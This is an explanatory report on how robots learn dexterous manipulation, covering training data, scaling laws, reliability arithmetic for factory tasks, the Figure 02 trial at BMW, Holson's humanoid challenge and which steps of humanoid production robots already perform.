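Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers who collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on their robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants it to eventually build itself. After four days of this process, in which people chose the job, supplied the data and ran the tests, Axol could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

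### Where the data come from

Each way of gathering data leaves something out, and the cheaper ones generally leave out more.

| Source | What it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Most forces and touch, and the natural speed of human work |
| First-person video | A person wearing a camera | Forces, touch, hidden fingers, and how a robot would have to move |
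| Instrumented gloves and hand-held grippers | A person wearing or holding a device | The robot's own arm, with its weight and limits |
| Simulation | Engineers to model the objects, then computer time | Accurate friction, soft materials and other physical details |
| The robot's own attempts | A robot, and people to judge and reset it | Tasks at which the robot never succeeds |

Generalist, a company that trains robot models mainly on data from wearable devices, was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week by late 2025, the work of 250 people at 40 hours each. Collecting data at the same rate by teleoperation would also require 250 robots working 40 hours a week, which would cost $7.5 million at $30,000 each, before repairs. Wearable data is cheaper still when people wear a camera or a glove while doing a job that someone is already paying them for. Figure and Tesla both turned to human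 video in 2025. Brooks cites a press report that Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick up objects.

Human movements may not suit a robot, whose arms have different proportions and joints. *EgoWAM* (2026) warns that training on human and robot movements together can degrade performance if it teaches motions the robot cannot carry out. To address this, it uses a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. A jar lid comes off the same way whether a person or a robot turns it, so what the model learns about changes in the scene applies to either body.

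Some robot data is still necessary. The model in *EgoVLA* (2025) was trained first on human video, but its developers still needed a moderate amount of robot data to deploy it. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the field as moving towards human video as the main source of training data, with a small amount of robot data for adaptation. The benefit of human data also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the benefit grew on every task tested as that training became more diverse.

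Simulation has the longest record of impressive results that did not spread. In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand trained for thousands of simulated years, all on one kind of object. The simulation varied friction, sizes and other properties at random, so that the real world would look like one more variation. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of trials on moderate scrambles and 20 per cent on the hardest.

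### What the scaling laws measure

Language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and developers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claimed the first such laws for robots in November 2025, on the basis of 270,000 hours of real-world handling. Its formula is

L = (K/D)^α,

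where D is the amount of data in the first, general stage of training, L is the model's error after further training on a particular set of tasks, and K and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The value of α matters a great deal. At 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. At 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much.

L measures how far the model's predictions are from the next movements in recordings it has not seen. An error of one millimetre counts the same in mid-air as at the rim of a socket, where it may determine whether the plug goes in. Each prediction also starts from a position the demonstrator reached, so L doesn't capture how the robot's own errors compound.

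Generalist ran separate tests on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were judging. A larger amount of general training raised the success rate when each model then had only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks. The best results, up to 99 per cent in certain cases, came from models that also had more than 550 hours of task data. More data therefore helped with real work, but the formula predicts L, not how much data a given success rate would require.

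*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the link in a more controlled experiment, which increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to 1,850, while keeping the robot data and the number of training updates fixed. The error in predicting where the wrist would go fell by 20 per cent on recordings from a real two-handed robot and by 15 per cent on simulated ones. If each further hundredfold increase cut the remaining error by 20 per cent, halving the initial error would take over a million times the original 18 hours of video. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent decline.

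On simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent. That is 13 more successes in 240 trials, which could be due to chance. A world-action model improved by a similar amount, which makes a small but real gain more likely. The models may have learned less from the extra video because the number of updates was fixed, and 1,850 hours is tiny compared with Generalist's collection. Even so, results improved for the wrist but not for the fingers, which matter most for assembly.

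Generalist's next model, GEN-1, released in April 2026, gives the strongest evidence that training on human data can make robots reliable. Generalist trained it on half a million hours of data from wearable devices and used no robot data until the final stage. The company reports that GEN-1, with about one hour of robot data for each task, had an average success rate of 99 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the general training. These averages match the results it published for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist says that GEN-1 did not reach 99 per cent on some other tasks.

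New tasks are a harder test. In August 2026 Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported trials on ten short tasks, including opening jars and handling zips. The model succeeded 59 per cent of the time after being shown one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised this to 83 per cent. Until recently, adapting a model to a new task typically took tens of thousands of updates, so teaching a robot a simple job now takes much less time.

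π0.7 shows a similar gap between old and new tasks. It often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it has seen, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain related skills. Diversity seems to matter more than volume here. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

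Nearly all these figures come from the companies that built the models, and each company tests its models on its own tasks. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that such claims are hard for outsiders to check because there are no widely accepted benchmarks.

### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are very far from having enough data. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that robotics has nothing comparable. Generalist's collection of half a million hours is equivalent to 57 years, so it would have to grow about 1,750-fold to match that duration.

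It may be possible to close this gap. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which 44,000 people working 2,000 hours a year could record in a decade. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion. A start-up couldn't afford that, but a large technology company could if it expected robots to be worth the expense. Working robots could also collect data, as Tesla's cars do, according to Scientific American. A fleet of 10,000 running 16 hours a day would record 58 million hours a year, although much of it would show the same few jobs. Customers will also buy that many robots only if they are already useful.

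An hour of reading may not be equivalent to an hour of handling objects. Scientific American also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models train on, though that text would take a person 100,000 years to read. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, however, and nobody knows how many hours of handling a robot would need for general skill. A robot factory also needs a narrower range of skills than a household, so it could automate many jobs before anyone closed Goldberg's gap.

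Goldberg also objects that pictures of people at work do not reveal their detailed movements, because it is hard to recover three dimensions from two. Motion-tracking gloves and grippers largely avoid this problem by measuring the movements directly, but video alone does not. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in estimating hand positions partly explain why more human video did so little to improve finger control.

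Brooks objects that video records neither force nor touch. He also doubts that robots should be learning a policy, which maps what the robot senses now to what it does next, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

π0.7 and GEN-1 partly answer him. The robots running π0.7 peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine with two-fingered grippers, using cameras and joint positions as their senses. Joint positions carry some information about force, because an arm that meets resistance lags behind its commands. Someone wearing a device also feels the object, so the recorded movements reflect a sense of touch even when the recording has no touch data. Practice can then teach a robot which movements work, without anyone measuring the forces. π0.7's spoken or written steps are a simple form of plan, too.

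But Brooks could reply that these tasks tolerate error. A cardboard box bends, and a shirt doesn't need to be folded to within a tenth of a millimetre. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that uses a few hours of practice data to improve performance on precise tasks, which suggests that its general models needed help with precision. A more direct test would be to train two robots to insert the same tight-fitting connectors, one with touch sensors and one without. If the robot without touch did as well after equal practice, Brooks's argument would be much weaker for factory work.

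### Would general AI bring robot control with it?

Binder argues that robot control may not need a separate solution, because an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Doing all the work of mechanical engineers and animators, for example, requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning, and an AI with those skills would need only a machine to control.

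Teleoperating a robot is a remote job, so much depends on whether the premise includes it. If it does, the conclusion is true by definition, but nobody could say that AI does every remote job until it had already learned to control robots. If it doesn't, most of what remains is screen work, where an engineer or animator can pause, undo a mistake and try again, which a robot can't do while a plug is slipping.

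General models help with planning. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Exame reports that π0.7 succeeded in cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task absent from its robot data, 5 per cent of the time without instructions and 95 per cent with human guidance. Ai and colleagues later trained a planner on such guidance, and across five tasks it did roughly as well as the human coach. A capable language model might fill the same role. But π0.7 could follow the steps only because it had already learned from physical data how to grasp, pull and pour.

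GEN-1 gives less support to the idea that dexterity comes with general intelligence. Generalist trained it from scratch on physical data instead of adapting a language model, and its success shows that a robot can become dexterous without first mastering remote work. Its success doesn't show whether an AI that had mastered remote work would quickly become dexterous, and nobody can test that until such an AI exists.

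Human operators are the closest available comparison, since they already have the general intelligence that Binder's argument assumes. Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms they had never used for that job. The operators succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts. π0.7, which also had no folding data from those arms, succeeded in 80 per cent. The operators' skill carried over well, as Binder would predict. But they had an average of 375 hours' practice at teleoperating robots, and the study included no beginners, so it does not show how well people would do with general intelligence alone.

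If an AI also needed a few hundred hours of practice, the delay would hardly matter, because one copy could pass the skill on to the rest. Response time is a harder problem, because a very large model in a distant data centre may react too slowly to catch a slipping part. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers also had network trouble when they ran its models from the cloud. A general AI would more likely plan the work and train small, fast policies to do the handling. This is robotics engineering, most of which can be done remotely. The AI could choose what to record, write the training code and study the failures much faster than Almond's staff did in their four days, but it would still have to wait for robots to carry out the trials.

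## How to tell whether a robot is good enough for factory work

A factory robot must be able to plug in a cable thousands of times a week, at the pace of the line and with hardly any help, so a video of it doing so once is not enough evidence. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed how close robots were to that standard on 14 tasks. They found robots picking goods commercially in warehouses, where the job is simple and the company can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Most robotic assembly was still confined to laboratories in February 2026.

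### Questions to ask about a demonstration

| Question | What can mislead |
|---|---|
| Did the robot control itself? | An operator may be out of shot, or the robot may be replaying a script that fails if a part moves |
| How fast was it? | Many companies speed up their videos, some by varying amounts |
| How many attempts did it make? | One good take may follow many bad ones |
| How often did someone help? | People may reset the objects or restart the robot between attempts |
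| Were the objects and the place new to it? | A robot may know only the key and lock it trained on |
| How many hours did it run? | Heat and wear may cause trouble only after days or weeks |

We can answer most of these questions from Figure's hour-long, uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages. Rivière and Denain put the robot's accuracy at over 95 per cent. It sometimes struggled but recovered without long stoppages. However, it was about four times slower than an average worker, and Figure didn't show it handling new types of package. An hour is also too short to reveal much about wear.

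DYNA Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots, has stronger evidence of endurance. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no interventions. Its robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. That still left about 2,000 rejected towels, and both napkins and towels are simple, uniform items.

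Speed claims need checking too. Rivière and Denain put the napkin robot at roughly 60 per cent of human speed. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, so their estimate implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin. That may be right for an elaborate fold, but it is slow for a simple one.

How much a success rate proves depends on the number of attempts. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A robot that succeeds in all of 20 attempts could therefore still have a failure rate of about 15 per cent. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At ten seconds each, these would take about three and a half days of continuous work, which any company that expects to sell factory robots could easily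 manage.

### Two thousand screws

Factories need such low failure rates because a product with many parts gives a robot many chances to make a mistake. One UBTECH humanoid contains over 2,000 screws of various sizes, according to two press reports on the company's new factory, Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* and Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. The reports probably share a source, so the figure may come from a single count, and it will differ for other companies' robots.

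Suppose a robot drives each screw correctly with probability p, and nobody catches its mistakes. The chance that all 2,000 are right is p²⁰⁰⁰. At 99.9 per cent success per screw, about 14 per cent of the finished robots have every screw right, and the average robot has two bad ones. The share with every screw right rises to 82 per cent at 99.99 per cent success, and to 98 per cent at 99.999 per cent. Developers of general-purpose models report success rates of about 99 per cent at best. At that rate, a robot would get all 2,000 screws right about twice in a billion tries.

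Real factories check their work, and this changes the result a great deal. Let q be the chance that an attempt fails, and c the share of failures that an inspection catches. If the robot gets one more try whenever the inspection catches a failure, a screw can end up wrong in two ways. The inspection may miss the failure, or it may catch it and the second try may fail as well. The chance that a screw ends up wrong is then

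q(1 − c) + cq².

The table gives the share of humanoids with all 2,000 screws right.

| Success per attempt | No inspection | Inspection catches 90%, one retry | Inspection catches 99%, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0000002% | 11% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 99.999% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

If a robot succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, catching nine in ten of its failures helps as much as making it ten times more reliable, and is probably much easier. A powered screwdriver can measure how far each screw turns and how much resistance it meets. A screw that goes in crooked usually tightens after too few turns, so the tool detects the fault without a camera.

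The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. It won't be if the first try stripped the thread, or if the robot misjudged the position and repeats the error. Failures may also come in clusters. If a badly set tool leaves 20 loose screws in one humanoid out of ten and none in the others, the average is still two per humanoid, but 90 per cent are perfect, compared with 14 per cent if failures were independent. A developer should therefore report how often the robot succeeds at the first attempt, how often it notices a failure, and how often it can fix one.

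### Supervision and speed

A person has to clear any failure the robot can't fix, so how much labour the robot saves depends on how often it needs help. Suppose a job has a cycle time of one minute and each failure takes someone five minutes to clear. If the robot needs help in 5 per cent of cycles, it stops about every 20 minutes, and one person can look after about four robots. At 1 per cent, it stops about every 100 minutes, and one person can look after about 20. In practice, one person could look after fewer, because two robots will sometimes stop at once.

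Retries also reduce how often a person has to step in. A factory making 10,000 humanoids a year would drive 20 million screws. At 99.9 per cent success, 20,000 first attempts would fail. If the robots noticed every failure and their second tries were equally reliable, only about 20 screws a year would need a person, compared with 2,000 at 99 per cent success.

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they don't consider speed the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours' worth of human work, and one ten times slower does two, so both fall short of an eight-hour shift. To match it, a robot has to work at 40 per cent of human speed.

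A slow robot is also more of a problem on an assembly line than in a laundry, because every later station has to wait for it. The manufacturer can put three slow robots side by side to keep up with the line, but it needs two extra robots, more floor space and a way to share out the parts.

Robots can work quickly when the handling is simple. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, works at close to human speed on each operation. Boston Dynamics' Stretch apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than people do. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in such warehouses at over 99 per cent, and possibly 99.9. But these machines aren't humanoids, and their work doesn't involve fitting parts together.

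### Tests of insertion, fastening and cable routing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a set of assembly task boards so that laboratories could compare robots on the same work. The boards have pegs and holes, gears, nuts and bolts, electrical connectors, belts and cables. A robot takes the parts from a kit and fits them to the board, and the tester records how many it installs and how long it takes. A person can be timed on the same board for comparison.

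Each kind of part tests a different skill. To insert a peg, the robot must align it and control how hard it pushes. A nut also has to start on its thread without going in crooked. To route a cable, the robot must hold something soft while guiding it through clips or around posts. The boards are easier than much real assembly in one respect, because they lie open in front of the robot, while a robot working inside a humanoid's chest would find its own hands in the way.

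The recent insertion results that Rivière and Denain collected come from separate set-ups, so they cannot be ranked against each other. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector, including USB and HDMI, with 100 per cent success, but took 27 seconds for each. The connectors were rigid, with no loose cable pulling on them. ByteDance's GR-RL threaded shoelaces through eyelets with 83 per cent success, at about a fifth of human speed. Skild AI's robot took at least three times as long as a person to put earphones into their charging case, and corrected some that were misaligned. Neither company showed its robot doing the same job with new objects.

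The most impressive claim comes from CATL, a Chinese battery maker that uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. CATL reports 99 per cent reliability at human speed, on connectors attached to flexible cables that twist and sag. Plugging in these connectors is much closer to building a humanoid than folding laundry is, though the figures are the company's own. Even at 99 per cent reliability, the connections would need to be checked. If a humanoid had 100 such connectors, only about 37 per cent of robots would have all of them properly plugged in.

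Connecting cables inside a confined space is harder. In Rivière and Denain's version of the task, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer case so that the machine starts. No robot had attempted this. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in power, USB and network cables, but only at sockets on the front of a computer.

Evidence on fastening is thinner still. A robot at Berkeley held shelf planks in position while a person drove the screws, and one of the planks had handles added to help the robot grip it. In a Xiaomi car plant, humanoids took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them on a fixture for tightening, according to Assembly Magazine. Leaving the tightening to other machines is sensible, since they have long been good at it. But the feeder and the fixture also remove much of the difficulty of finding the nut and lining it up.

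Competitions may produce more comparable results. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games added industrial assembly and material loading events, and a cable-connection challenge that tests vision, alignment and force control, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans to show further humanoid challenges, prepared with NIST and others, at a conference on 6–9 December 2026.

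### Figure 02 at BMW

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the company's Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts and passed them to the main line. The humanoid had to place its parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds. That is demanding for a walking robot, but the tolerance is 50 times looser than the tenth of a millimetre needed to insert a plug with a gap of that size.

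Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, which went into more than 30,000 X3 cars. It walked over 200 miles in roughly 1.2 million steps. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW Group says it lasted ten. At ten hours per shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part.

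Figure set three targets. A full cycle had to take 84 seconds, of which loading could take 37. The robot had to put all three parts in the right place in more than 99 per cent of cycles in each shift. And nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. Figure has not published how well the robots met any of these targets, as Assembly Magazine points out, but its mention of "every intervention logged" implies that there were some interventions.

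The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a cycle, loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84, so the robots completed only about 56 per cent of the cycles possible at the required speed. They may still have met the target whenever they were loading, because the 1,250 hours could include early testing and waiting for the line.

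The accuracy target was also less strict than it sounds. At the average of 240 cycles a shift, the 1 per cent failure rate it allowed means two or three bad loads a shift. At that rate, the robot could meet the target of zero interventions only if it corrected the bad loads itself or the welding cell could tolerate them.

Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often. It has to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space and get rid of the heat from its motors. In Figure 02, it also held a circuit board that relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist. The company removed this board and the moving cables in its next model, Figure 03, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

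All the public figures come from the two companies, and both had an interest in a good result. BMW says the pilot delivered "measurable added value", but the measurements it cites are the same totals of parts, hours and steps. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do one repetitive job in a working car plant for months. It is much weaker evidence that the robot was as fast or as reliable as the worker it stood in for, and the job did not involve joining parts by hand.

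### Humanoids and human workers in 2026

BMW continued with a Figure 03 project at the same plant. The robot moves components from containers into trolleys and can pull the trolley around. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, a BMW vice-president for logistics, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but were developing quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, which reports his remark, gives no figure for the difference. It also reports that Mercedes is testing Apptronik humanoids for sorting and handling components.

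Wieland's admission is credible because BMW has little reason to understate its own project. The admission and CATL's claim of human speed can both be true because the jobs differ. A robot that plugs in similar connectors at one station all day doesn't have to walk and handles little variety.

A humanoid also has to compete with other machines, not just with people. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the same newspaper that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. Rivière and Denain likewise expect purpose-built automation to beat a general robot that has learned only one task. A humanoid is worth buying only if it can switch between jobs that are each too small or too changeable to justify a special machine. A test of factory readiness should therefore include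 the time and data the robot needs to learn a new job.

### Holson's challenge

Factory trials usually test a robot on a job its maker has chosen. But any company could attempt the household tasks that Brooks cites against today's humanoids. Holson published them in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025, choosing tasks he thought would require advances in strength, touch, precision or control of individual fingers.

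| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
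| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson's rules addressed several common weaknesses of robot videos, but they required the robot to succeed only once. It had to be a general-purpose robot working autonomously, filmed in a single uncut take at normal speed, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

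Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported completing gold-medal tasks in three of the five events and silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company had adapted its existing general model, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same kind of task data, but without general robot training, completed none of the tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 tasks.

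The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. At that success rate, a robot has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a policy that fails about half the time can easily produce a video of a success. The company says it didn't try to maximise reliability, and the practice methods it has used elsewhere might raise the success rate, which is still far below factory standards.

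Physical Intelligence's robot could not complete two gold tasks within the rules because of its hardware. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which was not allowed, so the company did not claim that medal. The robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted the key dropped into the robot's hand and turned to the right angle there. In April 2026 GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange without tools, 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence had with one. That claim needs independent confirmation.

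Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months, and in his original post he thought the shirt might take three to ten years. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots have cameras near their fingers, which can show the rubber fingertips bending or the knife sinking into the bread. Like π0.7's vegetable peeling, this counts against Brooks's view of touch, at least for jobs where something visibly deforms.

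Holson still considers reliability and safety the main obstacles. He said the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times more data. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his second set of challenges, adds tasks that need speed and finer finger control, such as hammering a nail flush with the wood and sorting a hand of cards while holding it. Holson also responded to complaints that robots had waved sponges around without cleaning much. The new cleaning task is to remove a ketchup spill and leave no residue, so the judge looks at the counter instead of the robot's movements. He dropped the rule against sped-up video, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to obey it.

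### When will robots be dexterous enough?

Forecasts differ partly because people mean different things by success. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told journalists that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", not a five-year one, which would mean they arrive before March 2030. As Scientific American quotes him, he didn't specify a task, speed or level of reliability. Nvidia sells chips to robot developers, so it gains from optimism about robots.

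In September 2025, Brooks forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, which means after September 2035. This forecast has a clearer test because an accountant could check profit, though people could still disagree about what counts as "minimal dexterity". Brooks also expects plenty of humanoid robots within 15 years, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models, so his pessimism is mainly about the machines that companies are building now.

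Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. By early 2026 he had shortened this to "at least six", or 2032 at the earliest. He meant a product that people can buy, and noted that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a one-eighth-scale model Ferrari from written instructions. This task is closer to factory assembly than most household chores are, and one success is enough to pass. But the system must also pass several tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the forecast date for the whole question is not a forecast of when robots will be dexterous enough to build the car.

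Factories could have usefully dexterous robots well before homes do, and CATL's robots may already be an example. Brooks's forecast has already failed if those robots save the company more than they cost and if plugging in one family of connectors counts as minimal dexterity. A stricter test would require a robot to move from connectors to screws to gears without weeks of new training, and nobody has yet shown one doing that at human speed in a factory.

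## Which steps of making a humanoid robots do today

Humanoid makers divide production among people, fixed machines, robot arms and, in a few plants, humanoids. A fixed machine does one operation, such as winding copper wire into a coil, much faster than a person could. A robot arm can switch to another operation after an engineer reprograms it and changes its tool. The table follows production from raw material to finished humanoid.

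| Step | What does most of the work | Dexterity it needs | What humanoids do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, magnets and chips | Furnaces, presses and chip-making machines, which people maintain | Little in normal running, a lot in repairs | No known role |
| Motors and reducers | Machine tools and winding machines, with people to load, adjust and assemble | Moderate: close fits, brittle magnets, springy wire ends | Load similar machines at makers of car parts |
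| Circuit boards | Placement machines | Little, except for odd-shaped parts and repairs | Trials in electronics plants |
| Batteries | Fixed machines and robot arms, with people to join cables | Moderate, and high for connectors | Plug in connectors at CATL |
| Hands | People, with some automated equipment | Very high | No known role |
| Wiring | People | Very high | No known role |
| Final assembly | People, with robot arms, powered tools and lifting aids | High | Bring parts to the line |
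| Calibration and testing | Computers and test rigs, with people to handle the robots | Low to moderate | The new robot makes its own test movements |
| Moving parts about the plant | Driverless carts, forklifts and people | Low | Stack, load and carry |

### Parts

The earliest steps need the least manual work. A motor magnet starts as a molten alloy of iron, boron and neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Mills grind the cooled alloy to a fine powder, a press squeezes it in a magnetic field that lines up the grains, and a furnace fuses the powder into a block. In a modern chip plant, overhead carriers take silicon wafers through hundreds of steps, and people hardly touch them.

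People still have to make repairs when something breaks. A technician replacing a pump behind a chip-making machine has to reach around pipes and free a stuck bolt, and the next fault will be somewhere else. Repairs take little time per chip, but they are varied and hard to practise, so they may be among the last jobs robots learn.

Some of the work on materials is research. *带着上下游，人形机器人加速跑起来* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a steel sheet 0.2 millimetres thick that the Chinese steelmaker Shougang developed for humanoid motors. Its engineers spent a year on more than 600 trial recipes, and better robot hands would not have shortened this search much. A humanoid needs roughly 10 kilograms of the steel for its 40 to 50 motors, and rolling mills can produce it with little handling.

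Motors and reducers need more handling. Presses stamp the thin steel for the motors, and machines wind wire around it. But the wire ends spring about, and the magnets chip easily and jump towards nearby steel. Machine tools cut and grind the gears for the reducers, while people load the blanks, replace worn cutters and check the sizes.

Humanoids have begun loading production lines, though the known cases so far are in the car industry. Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that a manufacturer had nearly 20 of them loading and unloading a production line. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot called G2 cuts screw threads in aluminium seat-belt parts. A humanoid's aluminium frame needs the same kind of threaded hole. G2's fastest cycle took 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18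 for a worker, so at its best pace it finishes about 40 per cent more parts an hour.

Machines also make most of a circuit board, placing tens of thousands of tiny components an hour. People add awkward connectors and repair faults. The G2's maker says that in a trial at an electronics manufacturer, the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.13 per cent. The result would be impressive for a simple loading job and more so for fitting connectors, but Xinhua does not say which task it was.

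In battery production, robot arms sort and place the cells. Joining the cables is harder, but CATL's humanoids already do it on battery packs. A humanoid's hands are harder still to build, and human workers at Tesla reportedly fit many of the small parts.

The car industry has also struggled for decades to automate wiring. Machines cut the wires and crimp metal contacts onto their ends. People then lay the wires on a board, tape them into a bundle and thread the bundle through the product. In a humanoid, they also have to leave enough slack at each joint for it to turn without pulling on the cable, but not so much that the cable gets caught.

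Making soft covers for humanoids takes handwork. A Shanghai clothing firm now sews suits that cushion a humanoid's joints when it falls, according to People's Daily. Xinhua reports that robots from the Chinese company Aitu succeed 97 per cent of the time at separating pieces of fabric, for a single type of product and fabric. The robots also load sewing machines and lay pieces flat, but Aitu's general manager says humanoids still cannot run a whole production flow without people.

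### Assembly and testing

Final assembly involves screws, cables and heavy parts. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), the Xiaomi humanoids that place nuts for tightening in a car plant have reached a 98 per cent success rate. People succeed 99 per cent of the time, so the robots fail twice as often. Robots sorting console covers and folding bins in the same plant succeed 90 per cent of the time.

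After the robot is assembled, technicians calibrate it. The software needs the true angle of each joint and the position of each camera relative to the hands. If a shoulder is off by half a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away misses by 6 millimetres. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily that small differences, even in how tight the screws are, add up across the joints until the robot walks or grips badly.

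Much of this testing suits automation because the robot can move itself. A computer can move each joint through its range, check the result against the sensor readings and adjust the settings. A person still has to attach cables, lift a robot that has fallen and work out why it failed.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH's humanoids mainly supply materials within the plant. 张 and 刘 (2026) report in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人* that its Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots stack and unstack boxes, and load and carry materials. Depth cameras help them handle boxes that have shifted or are stacked differently. For final assembly, the company uses collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely beside people), power-assisted manipulators, driverless carts and worktables that rotate 360 degrees.

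We can infer some of the people's work from this equipment. A power-assisted manipulator typically bears the weight of a heavy part while a person steers it into place, and 张 and 刘 say that UBTECH wanted to relieve workers of heavy lifting. Kiến Thức reports that the collaborative arms help workers tighten screws and finish parts. Sözcü reports that people and specialised equipment still do much of the precision assembly. Human operators also work with the humanoids on loading and transport, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

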